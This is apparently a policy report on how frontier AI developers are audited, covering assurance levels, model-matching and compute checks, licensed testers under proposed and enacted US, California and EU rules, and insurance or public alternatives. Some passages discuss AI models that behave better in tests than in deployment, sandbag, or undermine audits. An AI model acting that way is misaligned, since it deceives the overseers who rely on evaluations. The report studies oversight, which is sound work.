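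### How far the comparison with Volkswagen goes

A model that behaves better in tests than in use resembles a car with a defeat device, and realistic tests can help detect both. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the instructions for their defeat device, so investigators could look for them in the software. Nobody writes such instructions in a language model. The behaviour, if it exists, is spread across billions of numbers that the developer adjusted in training, and researchers can so far only partly interpret those numbers.

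A legal definition based on purpose, such as the London High Court's definition of a defeat device, would not cover a model that learned by accident to behave well in tests. A rule about results would cover it by requiring the developer to show that its model behaves about as safely in real use as in tests, and to disclose any sign of evaluation awareness it knows about. A developer that published excellent test results while knowing that its model had recognised most of the tests would be deceiving people, even if it never intended the model to behave that way.

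The on-road test is also harder to copy for AI. A car emits NOx on every drive, so an hour on public roads is enough to reveal excess emissions. A model might misbehave only in a rare situation, such as when it has access to valuable files and no one seems to be watching. A tester could study records of real use instead, but those contain customers' private conversations and may not include the rare situation.

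### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit of a developer. The table gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Cost | Stated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
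| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs; computing records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, training data and relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
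| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their costs are loose guesses, and they assumed for the last two dates that large investments would begin soon. Several of them work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing. The paper's authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

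The biggest step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor checks that the tested model is the one in use and reruns some of the company's own tests, so it should catch a substitution like Meta's or a selective report. But the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, so a company that hid a whole model, as PIP hid its gel, could pass. OpenAI's autumn 2026 agreements probably fall short of even AAL-2, because they cover narrow questions and limit access to employees.

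### Which checks work?

**Private tests** prevent a developer from training on the questions as long as the questions stay private, which is difficult because the tester usually has to send them to the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on them. Testers can also include distinctive marker text, which may later reveal that a model has trained on the test. A stronger method is to run the test inside a sealed computing environment where neither side can see the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with PySyft software, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

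**Matching the tested model to the deployed one** requires a statistical comparison of their answers. Models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model often give different answers, but over many answers both should use any given word at about the same rate. If one version used a certain word in 50% of its answers and another in 60%, about 400 answers from each would usually be enough to tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues say that the limits of such techniques need more rigorous study. Little research has examined whether they would also reveal new standing instructions or a weaker filter, which may matter more to safety than a small change in the model. A tester would also need to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, such as software that makes the model run faster.

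Logs let an auditor see which tests the developer ran and which it left out of its report. The developer keeps the logs, so it could alter them, as Daihatsu's staff altered test records. Cryptography can make later changes evident, but it can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about it, but these proofs are not yet efficient enough for practical large-scale use.

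Checking **computing records** is the closest equivalent to comparing PIP's gel purchases with the number of implants it made. If a developer has 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and its declared work adds up to 8.1 million, the auditor can ask how the other 900,000 were used. They may have gone on repairs and idle time, or on an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues consider such accounting technically difficult, and expect auditors at the lower levels to take most claims about computing on trust. Such accounting would also miss changes that need little computing, such as switching off a safety feature.

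Detecting sandbagging is probably the least proven check. An AAL-2 auditor would look for signs of it inside the model, but an auditor who finds none cannot tell whether the model wasn't sandbagging or the method missed it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be "at least a few months" before models could plan in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. Those months have passed, so auditors can no longer rely on that estimate.

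**Staff interviews** need no new technology, and auditors in other industries have long relied on them. An engineer may know that the team tested 27 versions, or that someone relaxed a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewarding employees who report hidden systems. But interviews reveal little about a model that has deceived its own developer. They also depend on employees feeling free to talk, and Balesni says his former colleagues at OpenAI no longer do.

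## What do the new laws require of licensed AI testers?

Employees at an AI developer could talk to outside testers more safely if the law required the company to make its staff available. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require this of the largest developers. California has passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither forces a developer to hire one. European law requires outside assessment of only a few kinds of AI system.

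| Regime and status | Who chooses the tester? | Who pays? | Who supplies the model and information? | Who sees the report? | Who checks the tester? | What can the tester lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (proposed) | Developer | Developer | Developer, which must give access | Developer and officials; public with redactions | No licensor | Future business |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO (proposed) | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer, which must give access | Officials and developer at the same time; public with redactions | US Commerce Department | Its licence |
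| California, registered auditor (enacted, compulsory from 2029) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | State agency, after a complaint | Its registration |
| California, IVO (enacted, voluntary) | Developer, if it wants one | Developer | Developer | Developer | State agency | Its designation |
| EU AI Act, notified body (enacted, not yet applied to high-risk systems) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer and authorities | National authority | Its designation |
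| EU code of practice, outside evaluator (voluntary) | Developer | Left open | Developer | Developer and the European AI Office | No licensor | Future business |

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It had not become law by mid-November, when CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* still described a lack of federal AI rules. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

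The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers by size. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It counts as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Very large developers must meet the requirements for large ones as well as their own.

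#### Yearly audits for large developers

Every large developer would have to publish a plan, called a framework, for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Once a year, it would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed the plan. The auditor would need relevant experience but not a licence.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. This would presumably stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire if it still holds the stake from its 2025 investment. It is less clear whether the rule would exclude a business partner such as Accenture, because the bill does not define "financial interest".

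The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but the developer can still hire a more agreeable auditor next year. So q, the chance that an auditor loses a client by honestly failing it, stays the same.

The audit also covers only whether the developer followed its plan, so the auditor must report that the developer complied even if the plan was weak. TÜV Rheinland similarly checked PIP's procedures and not its implants. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

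#### Licensed IVOs for very large developers

A very large developer would also have to retain an IVO licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would judge whether the developer's plans, monitoring and precautions are good enough, including for models the developer uses only internally.

Under the bill, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody can measure either precisely, so two competent IVOs could reach different verdicts on the same model, which would encourage developers to shop for a lenient IVO.

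The bill's rules on access and reporting are stronger than those in any agreement developers have signed with evaluators so far. The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the IVO must describe any material limits in its report. The IVO must report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not withhold a bad report as Arconic withheld Test 5B. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any faults, and the IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.

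The public gets a redacted copy. The developer must justify its redactions, and officials who find them too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review them. When Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report, no public body had the role of reviewing the redactions.

If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, who supports the bill. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding by the Secretary.

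If the bill became law in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due around the end of August. Developers would have a year to comply from the day the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. If that happened in December 2027, they would have until December 2028. The duty would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence.

#### Independence from the whole industry

An applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of "the artificial intelligence industry", not only of the developer it assesses. This could close a gap in the AEF-1 standard, which lets a developer's competitor own a stake in the evaluator.

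Taken literally, the requirement is hard to reconcile with income from AI developers. The Under Secretary might settle for IVOs that manage the risk, as OSHA did with its "completely independent" laboratories. A very strict rule could exclude most people who know how to test these models, since even METR, which takes no money from developers, uses free tokens from them.

The bill leaves the details to regulations, which must cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report where their money comes from. As worded, the ban on pay that depends on results applies only to the yearly compliance audits. The Under Secretary could write a similar ban for IVOs but would not have to. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on how independent the IVOs were and whether there were enough of them.

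#### The developer picks its IVO

The developer chooses among the licensed IVOs and can replace the one it has. Switching would not hide a bad report, because the Under Secretary already has the old IVO's reports. But before signing a contract, the developer could ask several IVOs about their methods and hire the least strict, so that no bad report would be written.

The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time, including to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding, which is in effect a power to order back-checks. But the bill does not require any, and the board in Gujarat approved back-checks but never carried them out. The bill also does not settle whether the developer would choose the IVO for these extra assessments.

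#### Losing the licence when a verified model fails

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that a model the IVO had verified did not meet the standard. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make that correction. This exception would not apply if the IVO's own work was deficient.

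An IVO therefore has a strong reason to report what it finds. In the honesty condition, L now includes the profit from all its clients, and reporting honestly is its main way to avoid losing them. The rule also applies before anyone is hurt, because a model can fall short of the standard without causing an accident.

The rule may also encourage too many warnings. The honesty condition gave a threshold of 12.5% for a tester with four equal clients and a 50% chance of losing one through an honest report. If such an IVO cares only about money, it will report a suspected fault when it sees at least a 12.5% chance that the fault is real and will come to light. If it can word the criticism so mildly that the chance of losing the client is only 10%, the threshold falls to 2.5%. It would then report many faults that are probably harmless, and have a reason to describe a serious one in the same mild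 language. Officials who receive a list of 80 possible faults may not notice the serious one.

The exception limits this somewhat. To be protected, the IVO must have identified the relevant fault and recommended a correction that would have worked, so a vague warning would not be enough. But a long list of expensive corrections might protect it quite well.

An IVO that missed a fault despite careful work has no such protection. Because testers do not yet know how to detect sandbagging reliably, this could drive out good IVOs or keep them from applying. The bill also requires an IVO to file a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding no longer holds, but the IVO could lose its licence if it admits that it should have seen the fault earlier. A licensor could encourage such admissions by treating prompt corrections more leniently than concealed mistakes, though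 the bill's text gives it little room to do so.

If only two or three IVOs are licensed, the Under Secretary may also hesitate to make the finding that requires revocation, for the same reason that the four large accounting firms are hard to punish.

#### Immunity from lawsuits

The licence matters more because an IVO would have little else to lose. The U.S. House of Representatives bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. If the model caused a cyberattack that cost a company $2 billion, the company could recover nothing from the IVO, however careless the IVO had been. Under these terms, the women with PIP implants could not have claimed against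 TÜV Rheinland for the negligence that French courts found.

A reasonable argument for immunity is that a catastrophe could cost many times what any tester owns, and few organisations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But a law could have capped an IVO's liability instead of almost abolishing it. Developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, while the section on IVOs sets no fines for IVOs.

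### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records the passage and signature of SB 813, although some commentary describes the bill as having failed, perhaps because a committee held it back in May 2025. An earlier California law, SB 53, makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, and the new laws regulate the people who audit the claims in them.

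#### Registration for every AI auditor

From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Such an audit examines the controls and systems a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary study of a model's abilities may fall outside the rules.

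Registration is a much weaker check than a licence. To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services and a document explaining its procedures. It does not have to pass a test of competence first. The agency can investigate when someone reports misconduct, and can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

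Under the law, the auditor gives its report to the company it audits, and neither has to send the state a copy. If an auditor passes a bad system, officials may hear of it only from someone who has seen the report. The law does protect the auditor's employees who report a breach.

The rules on staff are more precise than those of AEF-1. An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company in a job with material responsibility for what the audit covers. Someone who ran a developer's cybersecurity tests until six months ago could not audit those tests, but a former salesperson could. The rules are looser for people who move from the auditor to the company. People working on an audit may not seek or discuss a job with the company while the audit lasts, but they can accept one the day after it ends. Earlier drafts would have made them wait 12 months.

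The rule on job talks would have barred the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic from working on a covered audit of that company. AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work or having interests that could reasonably impair their independence. A reasonable fee does not count as one. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the independence rules.

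#### Voluntary status as an IVO

SB 813 lets auditors apply for a more demanding status, that of an IVO. The Government Operations Agency will designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, an IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result, and the IVO must not depend on that company for its operations or management. The agency's procedures must let it consider conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses when it decides whether to suspend or end a designation.

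Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. These reports would help outsiders notice if an IVO is growing more dependent on one client. But no developer has to hire an IVO, so a developer that expects a bad result can avoid the assessment.

#### What an audit does in court

The law gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a developer that ignored its findings, because the report would show that the developer knew about the fault.

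According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have made a certificate from a lenient tester almost as valuable as one from a strict tester. The enacted wording lets a court consider how good the audit was, which gives a developer some reason to choose a tester that a judge would respect.

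#### The executive order

On 18 September, after the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up implementation. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law required. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reported that the agency must also complete the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027 instead of the start of 2029. The date from which auditors must register has not changed.

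The order also asked experts whether California should require IVOs to work inside developers' offices and verify the safety documents that developers file. On 18 November the state published recommendations that would make independent testing mandatory throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters reported that the four experts also proposed that the state license IVOs, revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to developers. In October, METR employee Rif Saurous had told a state senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

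Another recommendation is to add a surcharge to the fees developers pay auditors and spend the money on a public computing service. This would give developers a reason to buy less auditing, unless the state also fixed how much they must buy. All these ideas need new legislation, which California's lawmakers could propose from 7 December.

### Illinois, Connecticut and the White House

Illinois went further than California in July 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). These developers therefore cannot avoid an unfavourable audit by declining to have one. Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme for IVOs.

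The FRONTIER Act could undo part of this. Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, and it names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. California's rules for auditors might survive because they apply to auditors, not developers, but the mandatory testing that Newsom's experts recommend probably would not. Developers would follow one set of rules instead of several, but states could no longer try different ways of choosing testers and compare the results.

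The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that signed it would break no law by dropping its outside auditor or hiring one with close ties to the company.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses notified bodies, as the rules for medical devices do. It classes many uses of AI as high-risk, including software that selects job applicants, but lets most developers of these systems do their own assessments. A notified body is needed mainly for AI in products that already require one, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems whose developers have not fully applied the EU's technical standards.

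The developer normally chooses the notified body, which must be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body must also carry liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would need such insurance less, because victims could rarely sue it.

The most capable general-purpose models come under different rules. Their developers must evaluate them for "systemic" risks, those serious enough to affect the public on a large scale, and can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few testers,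 and developers conduct the search themselves.

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, in which case a public body chooses the tester. This power is meant for cases where the developer's information is insufficient or the Office is investigating a systemic risk, so it works more like an occasional back-check than a routine test.

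## Which other ways of choosing and paying AI testers have been proposed?

Most of the new laws and bills let the developer choose and pay its tester. This is partly deliberate for IVOs, because the idea comes from proposals in which testers compete for clients and so have a reason to find better and cheaper tests. Critics would rather have an insurer, a common fund or the government choose the tester.

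### The case for competition

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first set out the idea of regulatory markets for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they start from two problems: legislators cannot write technical rules for AI fast enough, and if the industry writes them instead, nobody accountable to voters has decided how much risk is acceptable.

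Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the outcome, such as an acceptable accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each carmaker would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch. A private regulator might, for example, collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving before it causes accidents. They think the public sector is unlikely to build such tools, but that private companies would invest in them if they could sell them.

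Hadfield and Clark's proposal also addresses tester shopping. Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because each would have to show that its approach meets the government's targets in order to keep its licence.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary certification scheme. A developer that opts in and earns a certificate gets protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The government can authorise many certifiers with different methods, since Ball thinks trying several approaches at once is the best way to find out what works. He wants certifiers to oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because developers adjust their models almost weekly and a rule written for one kind of model soon goes out of date.

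Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, promotes a similar scheme that calls the testers independent verification organisations (IVOs). Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard should be separate organisations. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act for similar reasons. He expects IVOs to do good work because they will have track records to protect and can lose their licences if their work is biased or shoddy.

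### Would developers choose good testers?

King writes that no developer wants an IVO that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. This is plausible, but a developer might be happy with a fast, cheap IVO that rarely finds anything wrong.

Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares IVOs to the credit rating agencies before 2008, when banks could shop for a top rating. Penalties came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. AI testers already feel some pressure to please the companies they test. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, says evaluators tell her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

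The case for competition therefore depends heavily on the threat of losing a licence. That threat is credible for self-driving cars because the licensor can count accidents, but catastrophes are too rare for this to work. Suppose the government accepts a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lenient tester lets its clients run a 1% chance. Over a five-year licence, the lenient tester has about a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophe, compared with 99.5% for a strict tester that enforces the limit. A licensor that looked only at outcomes would nearly always renew both licences.

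The licensor would have to examine the testers' work instead, which takes expertise. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that a government with enough expertise to do this would have much less reason to outsource the testing. A licensor does need its own experts, but it needs fewer to check a sample of the work than to do all of it. America's accounting regulator, for instance, improved audits by inspecting a selection of them.

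Assigning testers at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is meant to produce better tests, but testers could compete for the licensor's approval instead. Researchers in Gujarat paid assigned auditors more for accurate readings, and a licensor could similarly give more work to testers whose findings back-checks confirm.

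Fathom has moved closer to the critics' position. In June 2026 it argued that testing for catastrophic risks should be compulsory, and said that a competitive market suits voluntary testing for lesser harms "more naturally".

### Why AI is a harder case

Five features of AI limit what licensors can borrow from other industries.

Random assignment would work less well for AI than for Gujarat's hundreds of factories. There are only about six leading AI developers and a handful of testers, so the same pairs would soon be matched again.

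In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised testing organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. A licensor that closed one of them would remove a noticeable share of the world's testers.

Type approval works best when a design stays the same for years, but AI developers sometimes update a model while outsiders are still testing it. Some companies that run models for customers have also switched to weaker versions without notice when their computers were overloaded.

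AI testers have no agreed pass mark, whereas Gujarat's back-checkers could compare their pollution readings with legal limits. Brundage and colleagues report that AI testers disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability and often do not specify what a model must do to pass.

**Rare and very large harms** Aircraft manufacturers can learn from records of past crashes, but nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes. The first one could cost far more than any tester or developer could pay.

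### Compulsory liability insurance

Weil proposes that the law require frontier developers to insure themselves against claims for harm they cause. The insurer would assess the developer's safety, using its own specialists or an independent testing firm, and set a price. It would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose the client to another insurer if it overestimated it. It could also refuse to continue the cover until the developer fixed a fault. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge whether a model is safe.

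The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but unlike an auditor, the insurer would have its own capital at risk. If a fault raised the chance of a $200 million loss from 1% to 5% a year, an insurer that overlooked it would undercharge by about $8 million a year. Insurance also partly avoids the problem of the missing pass mark, because an insurer can charge a riskier developer more instead of passing or failing it.

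Weil notes that Underwriters Laboratories, one of OSHA's original testers, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy an appliance are mostly the people it could hurt, so they care about its safety. An AI model may harm people who have never used it, so its customers have less reason to insist on a strict tester.

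#### Can insurers cover AI?

Insurers are now trying to avoid AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that US state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Specialised AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. A fault in one widely used model could lead thousands of customers to claim at once, so insurers cannot rely on many good years to offset a few bad ones.

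According to CSIS, insurers also cannot see how their customers use AI or whether those customers have the safeguards they claim. CSIS therefore recommends licensing IVOs so that insurers have assessments to rely on. Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman make a similar point in Fortune (2026). If they are right, insurance can change who hires the tester, but someone must first build up the supply of testers.

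Insurance against cyberattacks is a cautionary example. LawAI, a legal research institute, says insurers struggled to estimate losses because most victims kept attacks secret and attackers' methods kept changing. CSIS says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

Weil replies that insurers have covered new risks before, such as satellite launches and nuclear reactors, without a history of losses to base prices on. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure, which would give developers a reason to be open with them. Annual policies could cover the whole company, with a new assessment after a major change such as a large training run. According to GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cover in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

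#### Losses too large to insure

Weil accepts that insurance works poorly for the most extreme risks. Suppose a fault raises the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.01% to 0.1% a year. Society's expected loss rises by $90 million a year, but that of an insurer with $1 billion to lose rises by only $0.9 million, so the insurer has little reason to spend more than that on finding the fault. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that insurance prices do not reflect.

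Several proposals would put more money behind these risks:

- Every frontier developer could pay a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give developers a reason to monitor one another.
- Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory public scheme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the risk and probably on the amount of computing.
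- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors receive regular payments but put up money that they stand to lose if a defined disaster happens.

All three proposals would still need someone to estimate the risk or define the disaster in advance. Sharing the cost among developers is the simplest because no one has to set a price beforehand, but developers could not cover a loss larger than their combined worth.

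### A common fund

Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, AI companies would pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In 2025 this would have been about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide which testers qualify, and choose and pay the tester for each job. It would also rotate testers so that none stayed with one developer for too long.

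A tester could then fail a developer without losing its next job, as long as the fund's managers did not object. This would make q in the honesty condition close to zero. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should both contribute. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding.

The scheme could raise plenty of money. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* puts the 2026 capital spending plans of the four largest data-centre companies at roughly $725 billion. If half of that counted as spending on general-purpose AI, a 0.05% contribution would raise about $180 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even their most thorough audits would cost several million dollars a year each, so the supply of qualified testers would probably limit the fund before money did.

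#### Would the companies control the fund?

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body, funded mostly by industry, that would test models up to 30 days before release. Developers would also help to design its first tests. Tech Trenches objects that companies that pay for a regulator gain influence over how much it can obstruct them. Hassabis modelled the body on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. A law professor who studied FINRA's cases from 2008 to 2013 found that it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger. The low number could mean there were few offences, but the professor considered the system a failure.

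The companies' influence depends largely on whether they can stop paying. If six companies contributed equally and voluntarily, any one of them could cut the budget by about 17% by leaving in protest. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. American drug companies, for example, cannot withhold their fees from a strict reviewer, though they still negotiate the terms as a group every five years. An AI levy would be safer if developers had no role in setting the tests or appointing the fund's managers.

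A fund also cannot make a developer give testers access. OpenAI limits what even an unpaid tester such as Transluce may see, so a central fund would need a law that guarantees access. If a single fund chose all the testers, its managers' favourite methods could also crowd out others, reducing the variety that Ball hopes for.

### Testing by the government

The government could also test models itself. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said outside audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. In May 2026 the White House was reportedly considering a review of new models before release, possibly overseen by intelligence and security officials. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that the review might have no power to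 block a model and that AI executives would help design it.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing systems, mainly in the United States, to see when the state does the work itself. The state tends to do more when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, claims are expensive to verify, the information is sensitive, or the industry has only a few companies. In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private testers collect and judge the evidence, and the state judges only the testers.

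Advanced AI has most of the features associated with public testing. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private testers could examine a company's management and security, and run tests that only involve asking the model questions.

Their study describes who does the testing but, as they acknowledge, doesn't measure how well it works. Aviation is also a less clear example of public testing than it looks, since Boeing's own employees made many of the findings on the 737 MAX. The recommendation still makes sense because a government can refuse to let a model be sold until it has seen what it needs, while a private tester must rely on the developer's consent or on a law.

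#### Staff and politics

The main practical obstacle is staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people. Hatheway says nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, which pays salaries that universities cannot match. Government agencies probably cannot match them either. UK AISI shows that a government can still attract experts. It reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million of annual funding. An early draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, $100 million a year. The FDA spends over 17 times that amount on reviewing drugs, though it also reviews far more products.

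Understaffed agencies cause delays. Amuse on X compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. Private testers could also cause delays if few qualified for a licence, but a licensor could at least admit more. A government could reduce delays by testing major new models itself and leaving routine updates to private testers.

A public tester can also have reasons to be lenient. Hatheway notes that the US administration's stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and officials who share that aim may not want to delay an American model. The FDA's approval of aducanumab, and its staff's recent complaints of retaliation, suggest that public ownership does not by itself protect a reviewer's judgement. Publishing the agency's reports and giving its leaders fixed terms would help. A public tester does have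 the advantage that a developer cannot take its model to a more lenient agency, as it could with private testers.

Another advantage the FDA has, and an AI agency would lack, is that drug trials have endpoints fixed in advance. A government tester of AI would have to decide, before seeing the scores, what result should stop a release. Otherwise it would end up negotiating each decision with the developer.

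The table compares the three proposals on the five features that make AI difficult.

| Difficulty | Compulsory insurance | Common fund | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few clients | Eased, because insurers have other business | Solved for testers, but the fund may depend on a few companies | Solved, unless the agency depends on developers' fees |
| Scarce expertise | Not solved; insurers need the same specialists | Eased over time, because steady funding could attract more people | Not solved; the agency must compete with private salaries |
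| Frequent changes | Eased, because a major change triggers a new assessment | Solved only if the fund pays for continuous testing | Solved only if the agency can retest quickly |
| No agreed pass mark | Partly avoided, because the insurer sets a price | Not solved | Eased, because the state can set one, though with little evidence |
| Rare and very large harms | Not solved above the amount the insurer can pay | Not solved; a mistaken tester loses little | Eased, because the state can act before any harm, but officials also lose little by being wrong |

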